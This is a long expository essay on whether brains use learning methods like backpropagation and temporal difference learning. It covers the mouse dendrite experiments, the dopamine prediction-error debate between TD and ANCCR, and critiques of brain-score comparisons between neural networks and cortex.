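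*Backpropagation and the Brain*, a 2020 review by Lillicrap, Hinton and others, generalised this idea. It suggested that feedback connections in the cortex alter the activity of earlier neurons, and that the change in each neuron's activity can act as its error signal. The brain would then not need a second network just to carry errors. In the chain with w₂ at −2, feedback that lowered the middle unit's activity from 0.5 would indicate that w₁ should decrease. The review offered this as a hypothesis about how brains could approximate backpropagation, and did not claim that anyone had observed a brain doing it.

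Together these proposals are a good answer to the claim that nothing like backpropagation could happen in a brain. They are much weaker evidence that it does happen, because a simulation can show only that a mechanism would work. In a 2021 survey of the field, Quanta Magazine reported that evidence from living brains "remains elusive."

### Teaching signals in mice

Pyramidal neurons, the most common neurons in the cortex, have one set of dendrites near the cell body and another at the end of a long trunk. Konrad Kording suggested in 2001 that a neuron could receive ordinary signals on the near set and teaching signals on the far set, which might let it use both at once. Blake Richards and his colleagues have since developed similar models.

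Testing the idea is difficult because researchers usually don't know what a neuron contributes to a task, so they can't tell whether it should become more or less active. Francioni, Tang and colleagues solved this in a 2025 preprint, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, by designing a task in which they decided what each neuron contributed. Nature published the finished paper in February 2026, according to the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*.

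The team picked eight or ten pyramidal neurons in each of six mice and divided them at random into two groups of four or five. A computer measured the neurons' activity and used it to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group (the plus group) turned the stripes toward a target angle, and activity in the other (the minus group) turned them away. A mouse received sugar water if it reached the target within 28 seconds. The researchers had set the target so that ordinary activity would reach it about half the time. Over two weeks the mice got better at the task, mainly because the minus neurons became less active while the plus neurons stayed about the same.

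During the task, the researchers filmed a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active. They recorded it at two points on each neuron, one close to the cell body and one far out on the trunk. The two signals usually rose together, so the team looked at what was left over:

leftover signal = signal in the far dendrite − signal expected from activity near the cell body

In all six mice, the leftover signal was higher in the plus neurons and lower in the minus neurons when the stripes were moving toward the target, and the pattern reversed when they were moving away. A single teaching signal broadcast to every neuron, which is how neuroscientists often think of dopamine, would have moved both groups in the same direction.

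This result is convincing because the neurons were divided at random. The two groups were mixed together in the same patch of cortex and differed, on average, only in what the computer did with their activity. In effect the computer gave each neuron a later weight with a known sign, like the 2 and −2 in the chain, and the signals in the dendrites came to reflect that sign. The pattern remained when the team looked only at neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations, which suggests that the plus neurons didn't look different just because their own activity moved the stripes toward the target.

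In other mice, the researchers used light to switch on inhibitory cells that quiet the far dendrites. The opposed signals disappeared, and the mice failed to learn the task. This is a controlled perturbation, but an imperfect one, because the light also made the neurons active less often. The researchers recalibrated the interface with the light on, so the mice should still have been able to reach the target, but the light could have disrupted something else the mice needed for learning.

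Some of the effects were small. A program could use the leftover signals from before the end of a trial to predict with 57% accuracy whether the mouse would succeed, compared with 50% for guessing. Francioni and colleagues also say they don't yet know where the signals come from, or how far they change synapses rather than help with the task at that moment. The work covers one area of the mouse cortex and a very unusual task, and the findings will be more secure once other laboratories have repeated them.

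### Several methods fit the same signals

Backpropagation and its rivals all send each unit its own teaching signal, so this experiment does not prove that the cortex uses backpropagation. One rival, target propagation, sends each unit the activity that it should have had. In the chain with w₂ at −2, the output would be correct if the middle unit's activity were −1, so that is its target, and the activity should fall from 0.5. With w₂ at 2, the target is 1 and the activity should rise.

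| Later weight | Signal under backpropagation | Signal under target propagation | Which way the activity should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | error × w₂ = 2 | target of 1 | up |
| −2 | error × w₂ = −6 | target of −1 | down |

The two methods send different numbers but push the middle unit in the same direction, so finding opposite signals in the two groups does not distinguish them. Feedback alignment would also produce opposite signals once its forward weights had adjusted. Francioni and colleagues accept that target propagation could explain their data. They also found that the signals followed changes in the error rather than the error itself, which doesn't match the standard form of backpropagation. They did not test whether errors pass backward from layer to layer, the process that gives backpropagation its name.

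The experiment therefore counts against the view that the cortex learns only from broadcast signals, but it doesn't show which neuron-specific method the cortex uses. Recording how neurons behave over time might help identify the method. Daniel Yamins and his colleagues at Stanford analysed 1,056 artificial networks and found that they could identify a network's learning rule from how some of its units behaved over time, Quanta Magazine reports. Nobody knows yet whether brain recordings would be good enough for the same analysis.

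### Hinton's change of view

Hinton spent decades looking for a version of backpropagation that brains could use. He opened a 2007 talk by recalling that when he told his daughter he finally knew how the brain works, she answered, "Oh, Daddy, not again." Unlike Crick, he also concluded that AI needed a new path, and he told Axios so in 2017. *What Neural Nets Really Are* quotes his remarks that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, that he didn't think the brain works that way, and that people clearly don't need so many labelled examples.

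This argument assumes that a learning method brains don't use will not get machines to human level. There is little reason to believe that. Even a proof that the cortex never uses backpropagation would show only that some other method works in brains, not how well backpropagation works in computers, where copying a weight is very easy. Hinton's point about labels was a fair criticism of many systems at the time, but it concerned what the networks were learning from. Language models later learned from ordinary text without human labels, and developers still used backpropagation to adjust their weights.

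Taking neurons as a guide may even have delayed backpropagation. The networks of the 1950s and 1960s mostly used units that switch abruptly from 0 to 1. A slight change to a weight usually has no effect on such a unit, so backpropagation has no gradient to use. *backstory of backpropagation* guesses that researchers kept these units partly because everyone "knew" that real neurons either fire or don't, but it presents bad luck as a more likely explanation.

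If researchers discovered that the cortex does use backpropagation, forecasts about AI should not change much either. A sufficiency argument would gain some support, since brains and networks would share a learning method. But they would still differ in their wiring and in what they learn from, and those differences could matter. To find out whether a network trained by backpropagation can translate a language or write a program, researchers can give it the task. The result is direct evidence about the network and does not depend on how the cortex learns.

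At the end of 2022, Hinton was still working on brain-like learning methods and proposed one called the forward-forward algorithm. A few months later he told MIT Technology Review that backpropagation might be a better learning method than the brain's. He said the largest language models had at most about a trillion connections, roughly a hundredth of the brain's number, yet GPT-4 knew far more than any one person. He was also struck that many copies of a network can learn different things and then share them.

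This is also an argument from brains to machines, and it has gaps. Like other arguments from quantity, it treats a weight and a synapse as comparable, but many of the brain's connections do jobs other than storing knowledge, such as controlling the body. GPT-4 was also trained on vastly more text than any person could read, so its knowledge may be better evidence of how much a network can store than of how efficiently it learns. The ability to share knowledge comes mostly from having identical digital copies, and would be just as useful with another learning rule.

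A fairer comparison would train the same network on the same data with each method. Akrout and colleagues did this with their more brain-like learning rules, and backpropagation performed slightly better. Nobody can run this comparison with the brain's own learning rule, because nobody knows what it is.

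## Dopamine and temporal difference learning

Temporal difference learning is a method for learning to predict rewards. Psychologists developed its main idea from animal experiments, computer scientists turned it into an algorithm, and neuroscientists then found signals in the brain that closely resemble the algorithm's central quantity. This is probably the best-known match between an AI method and the brain, and people have used it to support claims about what AI needs.

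Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace the idea of prediction errors to experiments such as Leon Kamin's on rats. Kamin first taught rats that one cue predicted an outcome, then presented a new cue together with the old one. The rats did not learn about the new cue, although the outcome followed it every time, because they already expected the outcome from the old cue. This effect, called blocking, suggests that animals learn when an outcome differs from their prediction. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed this rule as a formula in 1972, but it treated each trial as a single event and ignored timing within the trial. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the formula to events that unfold over time.

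### How the error moves from reward to cue

The learner gives every situation, or state, a value V, which is its estimate of all the reward still to come from there. Whenever it moves from one state to the next, it calculates the temporal difference error:

error = r + gV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received during the step, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive error means things have turned out better than V(now) implied, so the learner raises V(now) by the error multiplied by a learning rate.

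Suppose a tone sounds at an unpredictable moment, followed by a pause and then juice worth 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let g and the learning rate both be 1. The values of the tone and the pause start at 0, and the value of the time before the tone stays at 0.

| Trial | Error as the tone starts | Error as the pause starts | Error as the juice arrives | Values afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
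| 1 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | tone 0, pause 1 |
| 2 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | tone 1, pause 1 |
| 3 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | tone 1, pause 1 |

The error starts at the juice and moves back one step per trial until it reaches the tone. If the juice does not arrive on a fourth trial, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. With a more realistic learning rate, the shift from juice to tone takes many more trials.

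On the second trial, the learner raised the value of the tone before any juice arrived. Learning before the outcome is useful in a long game, because a program can learn that a position is bad from the position that follows it, without waiting to lose. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the early 1990s and reached human level on the slow computers of the time.

### The match with dopamine

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others, and researchers had long suspected that it played a role in reward. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the temporal difference error with recordings from dopamine neurons in macaque monkeys. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, between 55% and 80% of the neurons behaved much like the error in the table. They fired more for an unexpected reward or a cue that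 predicted a reward, did not react to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward did not arrive.

Other laboratories have repeated this result in several species and with several recording methods, and Dudhabhate and Costa consider it one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. Experiments that controlled the neurons directly provide stronger evidence than correlation. Steinberg and colleagues used light to switch on dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment, and the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. But dopamine neurons vary, and many don't signal anything like this error. The match is clearest in neurons that reach the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain, so most later experiments measured dopamine there.

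Distributional reinforcement learning took the comparison further. Ordinary temporal difference learning predicts only the average reward, but researchers at DeepMind found in 2017 that game-playing programs did better if they learned how likely each possible reward was. One way to do this is to use many predictors that react differently to good and bad surprises.

Suppose a reward is either 1 or 9, with equal chance. A predictor that learns equally fast from rewards above and below its prediction settles around 5. One that learns three times as fast from rewards above its prediction settles around 7, where the upward and downward adjustments balance (3 × 2 = 1 × 6). One that learns three times as fast from rewards below its prediction settles around 3. A reward of 6 is then 1 below the optimistic prediction, 1 above the neutral one, and 3 above the pessimistic one.

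Dabney and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional Code for Value in Dopamine-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this pattern in recordings from mice that received drinks of seven sizes. Each dopamine neuron had its own reversal point, the size of drink at which its response changed from a dip to a burst. Neurons with higher reversal points also reacted more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory requires. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar diversity in single neurons of a primate's anterior cingulate cortex, including differences in how fast the neurons learned from good and bad surprises.

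The prediction was impressive because, without the theory, a researcher could easily have taken the differences between neurons for noise. The evidence is still correlational. Neurons could differ in their reversal points for some other reason, and nobody has shown that an animal needs these differences to learn about the range of rewards.

### Looking backward from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) at the University of California, San Francisco, made the most direct challenge to the temporal difference account. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, they proposed that animals learn mainly by looking backward, searching their memory for what came before an important event. Their model is called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations, pronounced "anchor").

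ANCCR learns how often a cue comes before a reward, compared with what chance would produce. It then uses Bayes' rule to convert this into a prediction:

chance that reward follows the cue = chance that the cue came before a reward × (rate of rewards / rate of cues)

For example, suppose a tone sounds 100 times and juice comes only after ten of the tones. Looking back, the animal finds that the tone preceded every reward, so the first term is 1. The second term is 10/100, so the prediction is 10%. In this model, dopamine signals that the cause of the present event is worth learning.

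The two accounts usually predict similar dopamine signals, so the older experiments could not distinguish between them. Jeong and colleagues designed 11 tests in which the predictions differ, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice with a fluorescent sensor. The table gives five of the tests, with the temporal difference predictions that Jeong and colleagues derived.

| What the mice experienced | Temporal difference prediction | ANCCR prediction | Result |
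|---|---|---|---|
| Their first drops of sugar water, at random times about 12 seconds apart | Response to sugar shrinks slightly | Response grows | It grew in every mouse |
| A permanent change in the wait after a tone, from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the tone falls | Little or no change | No significant change |
| A tone that no longer brings sugar | Response to the tone falls to zero as licking stops | Response stays positive | It stayed positive long after licking stopped |
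| A second tone before the first tone's sugar has arrived | A dip | A smaller but positive response | A smaller but positive response |
| Two cues in a row before sugar, with dopamine suppressed from the second cue onward | No learning | Slower learning | Every mouse learned |

The result of the first test is especially hard for the temporal difference account to explain. An unpredicted reward should produce the largest possible error, so the response should not grow. Jeong and colleagues also checked whether the mice had simply needed time to discover that they liked sugar, but the mice licked eagerly from the first drop.

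Studies disagree about whether the dopamine response shifts gradually from reward to cue. Jeong and colleagues looked for a response that moved gradually backward through the wait, as the error does in the three trials above, but saw only a growing response at the cue. Amo and colleagues reported a gradual shift in the same year.

All these tests depend on assumptions about the animal's states. The formula assigns values to a list of situations, but nobody can observe which situations a mouse distinguishes. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that a different list might make the temporal difference account fit their data. They object, with some justification, that this freedom makes the account impossible to refute at present.

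### Ten times the wait, a tenth of the trials

In 2026 the same laboratory reported that mice learned to expect a reward after about the same total training time whether they had many trials or few, a pattern that neither psychologists nor computer scientists had built into their standard models. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained two groups of 19 mice to expect sugar water after a brief tone. One group waited about 60 seconds between trials and had 50 trials a day, while the other waited about 600 seconds and had six. The first group needed 94 trials on average to start licking at the tone, and the second needed 8.8. Both groups therefore took about an hour and a half of training, and nine-tenths of the first group's trials made no difference to how soon they learned.

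The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 trials in one group and 3.6 in the other. Groups with waits of 30 and 300 seconds also fit the rule. It did not hold for a wait of an hour, when the mice took 3.6 trials to learn instead of the predicted 1.3.

Burke and colleagues then tested several other explanations. Mice that had only six trials a day but waited 60 seconds between them learned slowly, so the advantage didn't come from having few trials a day. In another group, the tone still sounded every 60 seconds but brought sugar only half the time, which doubled the time between rewards. These mice learned after about 45 rewards, roughly half the usual number. The pace of learning therefore seems to depend on the time between rewards rather than the time between cues.

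ANCCR explains why this should happen. The animal updates its backward-looking memory only when a reward arrives, but it continuously tracks the rates of cues and rewards. For Bayes' rule to give a sensible answer, the memory and the rates have to cover the same stretch of the past, so if rewards come a tenth as often, each one has to change the memory ten times as much.

Temporal difference learning doesn't explain why the learning rate should scale with the time between rewards, because the modeller normally chooses the rate. Burke and colleagues found that a temporal difference model came fairly close to the mice's behaviour once they scaled its learning rate this way, though it still fitted worse than ANCCR. The result therefore reveals a serious gap in the standard account, but it doesn't show that dopamine signals something other than prediction error.

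### The defence

In the main defence, *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) at Harvard University trained 30 mice with an odour (odour A) that was followed by water on 75% of trials. They then divided the mice into three groups. The first continued as before. The second also received extra water without warning, in trials that had previously been blank. The third received the same amount of extra water, but after a new odour.

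A traditional measure of how much a cue tells an animal about reward is the chance of reward with the cue minus the chance without it. For odour A this was 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 in both groups of mice that got extra water. Even so, mice that received the extra water without warning licked less at odour A, while those whose extra water was announced licked about as much as before. The dopamine response to odour A fell in both groups, but much less when the extra water was announced.

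ANCCR predicts nearly the same response in both groups, because odour A came before the same share of rewards in each. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of the model's settings, and none reproduced the result. A temporal difference model can explain it through the value of waiting. The error when odour A arrives is gV(odour A) − V(waiting). If water may come at any moment, waiting already has some value, so odour A adds less. To use made-up numbers, if g is 1 and odour A has a value of 0.75, the error is 0.65 when waiting has a value of 0.1 and 0.35 when waiting has a value of 0.4. When another odour signals the extra water, that water is always at least a few seconds away during waiting, so it adds less to the value of waiting.

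This worked only when the model had suitable states. A model that left out the time between trials predicted no change in either group, and one that timed the whole interval perfectly predicted a fall in both. The best model had two waiting states, one for just after a trial and one for when the next trial could begin. That looks like the freedom that Jeong and colleagues had criticised. Qian and colleagues partly answer this criticism by showing that small neural networks learned similar states when trained only on the odours, the rewards and the temporal difference error.

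In a reply from the San Francisco laboratory, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) argues that mice treat different cues for the same reward as partly equivalent, and that ANCCR fits Qian's data once it includes this. The preprint also tests a new prediction. Mice learned that either of two tones could bring sugar, then had five days on which the first tone brought nothing. For some days after that, they heard only the second tone, which still brought sugar. When the first tone brought sugar again, the mice relearned it slowly, as if the rewards after the second tone had erased the old memory. ANCCR predicts this because those rewards arrived without the first tone. Rival models in which the animal stores the old memory under a separate context predict fast relearning.

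Each side has kept its model consistent with the data by adding an assumption about how mice represent the task, and each laboratory mostly tests its own model. An experiment that both sides agreed on in advance would be more useful than fitting the models again.

### A circuit that subtracts

In the preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), from the same Harvard group, asked how the brain could calculate the error. They studied D1 neurons, which influence the dopamine neurons and are one of the two main neuron types in the nucleus accumbens. In mice that had learned nothing about the task, they used light to activate these neurons in seven patterns, including steady pulses, a rising ramp and a falling ramp.

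If the activity of D1 neurons represents value, the dopamine response should follow the version of the formula for continuous time:

error = rate of change of V + ln(g) × V

When g is 1, ln(g) is 0 and only changes in value should affect dopamine. When g is below 1, ln(g) is negative, so a high but steady value should push dopamine slightly below its normal level. As predicted, Campbell and colleagues found that dopamine rose when stimulation began, dipped when it ended, and stayed below normal during steady stimulation, falling further below when the stimulation was stronger. A model with one such subtraction accounted for about 81% of the variation in dopamine release in data not used to fit it, and more complicated models did no better. The best estimate of g was 0.53 per second. One earlier study of mice found 0.56, though another found about 0.9.

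The group also silenced the nucleus accumbens with a drug while mice worked for real water. The dopamine neurons' response to predicted water then became much stronger, but their response to unpredicted water did not, and their response to the cue weakened. The formula implies the same pattern, since without V(now) nothing is subtracted from an expected reward, and without V(next) the cue produces little prediction error.

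This is much better evidence than a resemblance between two curves. It shows that the circuit can subtract one moment's signal from the next, but it explains neither how the animal learns its values nor the rule about the time between rewards.

A virtual reality experiment supports the same conclusion. In The Transmitter's essay *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, a neuroscientist whose group ran the experiment describes suddenly teleporting mice closer to a reward or further from it. Dopamine briefly rose when the mice moved closer and fell when they moved further away. The neuroscientist reports that ANCCR's published code does not reproduce this result, although Jeong and colleagues claimed that it did.

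There is good evidence that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens often tracks changes in expected reward. The evidence that mice learn by the textbook temporal difference algorithm is much weaker, and the results on spacing and first rewards count against it.

### What people have concluded about AI

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and three other researchers make the most careful argument in this area from brains to machines in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017). They say that neuroscience can inspire new algorithms and validate existing ones. If an algorithm is found in the brain, they argue, it is more likely to be a useful part of a general intelligence, and engineers have a reason to persist with it even when it performs poorly.

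This advice is sensible for an algorithm that nobody has managed to test properly, but it matters much less for one that already works. TD-Gammon was already playing backgammon well when the 1997 paper on dopamine appeared, and distributional learning had improved game-playing programs before anyone looked for it in mice. As with backpropagation, engineers already had direct evidence about the machines, so a match with brains added little.

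A match might still tell us something about abilities that no machine has shown, but mice and monkeys have this dopamine system too. Whatever the system contributes to human intelligence, it cannot be enough to produce the abilities that people have and mice lack.

AI results are also used as evidence about brains. The Transmitter cites the success of temporal difference learning in AI against Jeong and colleagues' claim that looking backward makes better use of memory. That success shows that the algorithm can work with little memory, but it is weak evidence about what mice do, because their brains may have evolved to use a different algorithm.

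*Reward Is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, goes much further. It proposes that trying to maximise reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce perception, language, social skill and eventually general intelligence. A squirrel that needs food, for example, must learn to see nuts, handle them and remember where it buried them. Sutton also helped invent temporal difference learning, and the dopamine findings make the proposal sound more plausible because they suggest that brains learn from reward. But the proposal doesn't specify how an agent should learn, so the dopamine account gives it little support, and it could still be true if that account were wrong.

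Animal experiments also suggest that reward is only part of how brains learn. Dudhabhate and Costa cite work by Edward Tolman and others in which animals exploring freely learned associations without any reward and used them later. Silver and colleagues could reply that such learning exists because it eventually helps animals get rewards. That may be true of evolution, but it makes the proposal harder to test, because almost any ability could count as serving reward somehow. Language models are also hard to reconcile with the proposal, since they gain much of their ability by predicting text before developers train them on rewards.

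In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described a man who had lost his emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions may help people in something like the way a value function (the V in the formula) helps a learning program, by letting them judge how well things are going before the final result is known. He expects value functions to become more important in AI.

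This is thin evidence about machines. It rests on one man with a naturally occurring brain lesion, who may have lost other abilities along with his emotions. The dopamine experiments don't test the interpretation of emotion as a value function, because they measure how animals predict drops of sugar water, not how people make financial decisions. The claim that a value function is necessary also has a counterexample. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 reasoning model without a separate value function, by comparing the final scores of several attempts at the same problem.

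Sutskever claimed only that value functions should make learning more efficient, and that a system could do the same things without them, but more slowly. Engineers can test this without studying patients, by training the same model with and without a value function and counting how many attempts each version needs to learn.

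## Measuring how closely artificial networks resemble brains

Dopamine seems to match one quantity in one algorithm. Researchers also compare whole networks with whole brain areas, usually using a brain score, which measures how well activity in a network predicts activity recorded from a brain. Some people have concluded from high scores that networks work the way brains do. Anyone who adds that a brain-like network will be capable is making a sufficiency argument, using the score in place of knowledge of the brain's method.

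### How researchers calculate a brain score

A researcher shows the same pictures to a monkey and to a network, records the monkey's neurons, and saves the activity of the units in one layer of the network. For each neuron, the researcher then fits a linear formula:

predicted response = c + b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bₙaₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activities of the network's units, and the researcher chooses c and b₁ to bₙ to bring the predictions as close as possible to the recordings. The researcher then tests the formula on new pictures, because with enough units it could fit almost any recordings exactly. For one area of the brain, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used recordings from 168 electrodes of responses to 2,560 pictures. They fitted the formula to the responses to 90% of the pictures, calculated the correlation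 between predicted and real responses for the rest, and did this ten times.

A neuron doesn't respond identically each time the same picture appears, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1 with its responses. The highest correlation it could reach is the noise ceiling. Suppose a neuron's responses to two showings of the same pictures correlate at 0.64. A model that perfectly predicted the repeatable part of the response would have a correlation of √0.64 = 0.8 with a single showing. A network that reaches 0.4 therefore scores 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. A model that explains 100% of the "explainable" variation has reached the ceiling, which may be very low.

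A high score can also come from simple features that the network and the brain share. Suppose a neuron responds to faces, and faces are the only round things in the pictures. A network that detects only roundness would predict the neuron's responses perfectly. Testing on new pictures wouldn't reveal the difference if faces are the only round things in those too.

### Accurate vision models stopped fitting better

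The inferior temporal (IT) cortex is the last stage of the pathway that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, compared many networks and found that those better at sorting pictures into categories were also better at predicting the responses of IT neurons. Their best network accounted for about half of the explainable variation in those responses. They used brain data only to fit the linear formula that predicted the responses from the network's activity, not to train the network. This suggested that engineers who improved object recognition would produce better models of the brain without trying to.

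In *Brain-Score*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) turned the method into a public ranking. They assumed that the networks most similar to the brain in function would also have the most similar mechanisms. The ranking can't test this bridge premise.

Later, higher accuracy no longer meant a closer fit to the brain. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on three sets of IT recordings from the Brain-Score website, recent networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made worse predictions. The same trade-off appeared among 135 networks tested on other recordings from two monkeys. Those recordings showed which parts of a picture made the neurons respond. IT neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that usually appear near faces, while the best-fitting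 units in highly accurate networks often responded to the background.

Linsley and colleagues then trained six networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people had marked as important in an online game. These networks predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the others, without the usual trade-off against accuracy. The problem therefore seems to lie more in training than in architecture. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures in the new recordings, but the older recordings used far more and showed the same trend.

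Linsley's team compared networks that other people had built, which differed in many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf ran a more controlled test by training over 600 networks themselves. They measured a neural score across four visual areas and a behavioural score, which reflects whether a network confuses the same objects as primates do. Their fitted curves were:

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55/C^0.16

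behavioural score = 1 − 1.4/C^0.06

C is the amount of training computation, in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations. The table shows what the curves imply.

| Training computation (operations) | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The neural score levels off at 0.48, while the behavioural score keeps rising. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. Their result supports a plateau rather than the decline that Linsley and colleagues reported. The plateau is the safer conclusion because Gokce and Schrimpf used more comparable networks. Schrimpf also led the creation of Brain-Score, so he had no obvious reason to want this result.

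Object recognition kept improving after brain fit had nearly stopped improving, so a brain score would have helped forecasters little in judging which of the larger networks was most capable.

### How sentence order inflated the language scores

Schrimpf also led the best-known study of language, *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), which compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening. GPT2-XL, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, fit the recordings best and explained 100% of the explainable variation in one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to fit better. Even untrained models, with random weights, fit surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language, and that a model's architecture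 contributes a lot to its fit.

A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) and more fully in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). The group found a serious problem in how the original 2021 study had divided the data. In the main dataset, people in a scanner read short passages one sentence at a time. The study had randomly assigned sentences to the fitting set and the test set, so sentences from the same passage ended up in both.

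Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring sentences tend to produce similar recordings. If the activity at one point in the brain is 5.0 during the first sentence of a passage and 5.4 during the third, someone could guess about 5.2 for the second without reading it.

The Los Angeles group built a model that contained no language, only information about which sentences were close together in the same passage. When the group divided the data at random, this model predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three datasets. When the group instead kept whole passages, sentences or stories out of the fitting set, the model's score necessarily fell to zero. GPT2-XL's score also fell, though not to zero. In the main dataset, the GPT2-XL layers that had fitted best with the random division now tended to fit worst.

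Among models that take context into account, the link between how well a model predicts words and how well it fits the brain also disappeared. These models all still fit the brain better than models that give each word the same list of numbers regardless of context, which was one of the 2021 findings.

Hadidi and colleagues next asked how much of GPT2-XL's remaining success came from simple features. They used this calculation, where "explained" means the share of variation in brain activity that a model predicts:

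share due to simple features = 1 − (explained by both − explained by simple features) / explained by the language model

Suppose a language model explains 4% of the variation, simple features explain 3.8%, and the two together explain 4.3%. The language model adds only 0.5 percentage points beyond the simple features, so those features account for 1 − 0.5/4, or 87.5%, of the variation the model explains.

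In the main dataset, three simple features accounted for over 85% of what GPT2-XL explained: a sentence's position in the passage, its number of words and a fixed list of numbers for each word. In the other two datasets, position and number of words alone accounted for over 80% and nearly 100%. These two features also accounted for almost everything the untrained model explained, so its score is not evidence that the architecture itself is brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues also found that GPT2-XL predicted only about 3% of the raw variation in the main dataset.

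A word's position in a sentence may not be an entirely trivial predictor of brain activity. In one dataset, activity rises through a sentence as people work out its meaning, so a model that uses only word position could partly be tracking comprehension. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether it is.

### What the critics left standing

Neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed a 2025 draft of the Los Angeles paper in *Open reviews* (2025). He agreed that it was "unequivocally correct" about important mistakes in earlier work, but he worried that people would use it to dismiss the whole field. The three datasets are small, with ten, five and five participants, and he thought their design was unusual. He pointed to a study of about 100 people by Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King that had divided its data properly and did find a link between word prediction and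 brain fit. Hadidi and colleagues largely accept this in the published paper. Of the 28 language studies they checked that used other datasets, only one had divided its data at random.

Language models therefore do seem to match brains to some extent, but the reason is less clear. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth, in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024), found that the layers best at predicting upcoming words were not the layers that fitted the brain best. They suggest that language models fit brains because the models capture many different features of language, whether or not brains learn by predicting words. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found a match in Mandarin, English and French speakers listening to stories, but neither how surprising the words were nor how much the layers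 compressed the information explained which layers fitted best.

### The argument doesn't run backwards

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), argue that many claims of resemblance rest on a mistake in logic. If a model works like the brain, its activity should predict the brain's activity, but a model can also predict the brain's activity without working like the brain. For example, the shadow on a sundial predicts the position of a clock's hour hand very well, even though sundials and clocks work in different ways.

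If any model that works like the brain in the relevant way would score well on a test of its predictions, then a low score shows that a model doesn't work like the brain in that way. A high score doesn't prove a shared mechanism, because a model that works differently might also predict well.

A high score is evidence that a model shares the brain's mechanism to the extent that a model with a different mechanism would be unlikely to get one. But different models often get high scores. Storrs and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* that what the networks shared, such as layers of filters that each cover a small part of the picture, seemed to matter more than their differences.

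In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), Avitan and Golan measured how often a similar method picks the wrong model. They took 20 vision models and fitted each to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then generated artificial judgements from one model at a time and checked whether that model fit them best. Even with millions of judgements, it did so less than 80% of the time. Real brains are a harder case because the correct model is probably not among the candidates.

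In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that researchers should change one feature of a picture at a time and see whether people and networks react alike, instead of predicting responses to large collections of pictures. For example, many networks trained on ImageNet label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant because they rely more on texture, while people usually call it a cat because they rely more on shape. A score on ordinary photographs can easily hide this difference.

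James DiCarlo, Yamins, Schrimpf and others replied that a science of vision needs models that can predict the response to any picture, and that critics should turn their experiments into further benchmarks. This is a good defence of networks as the best models available, but it doesn't justify inferring from a high score that a network shares a mechanism with the brain.

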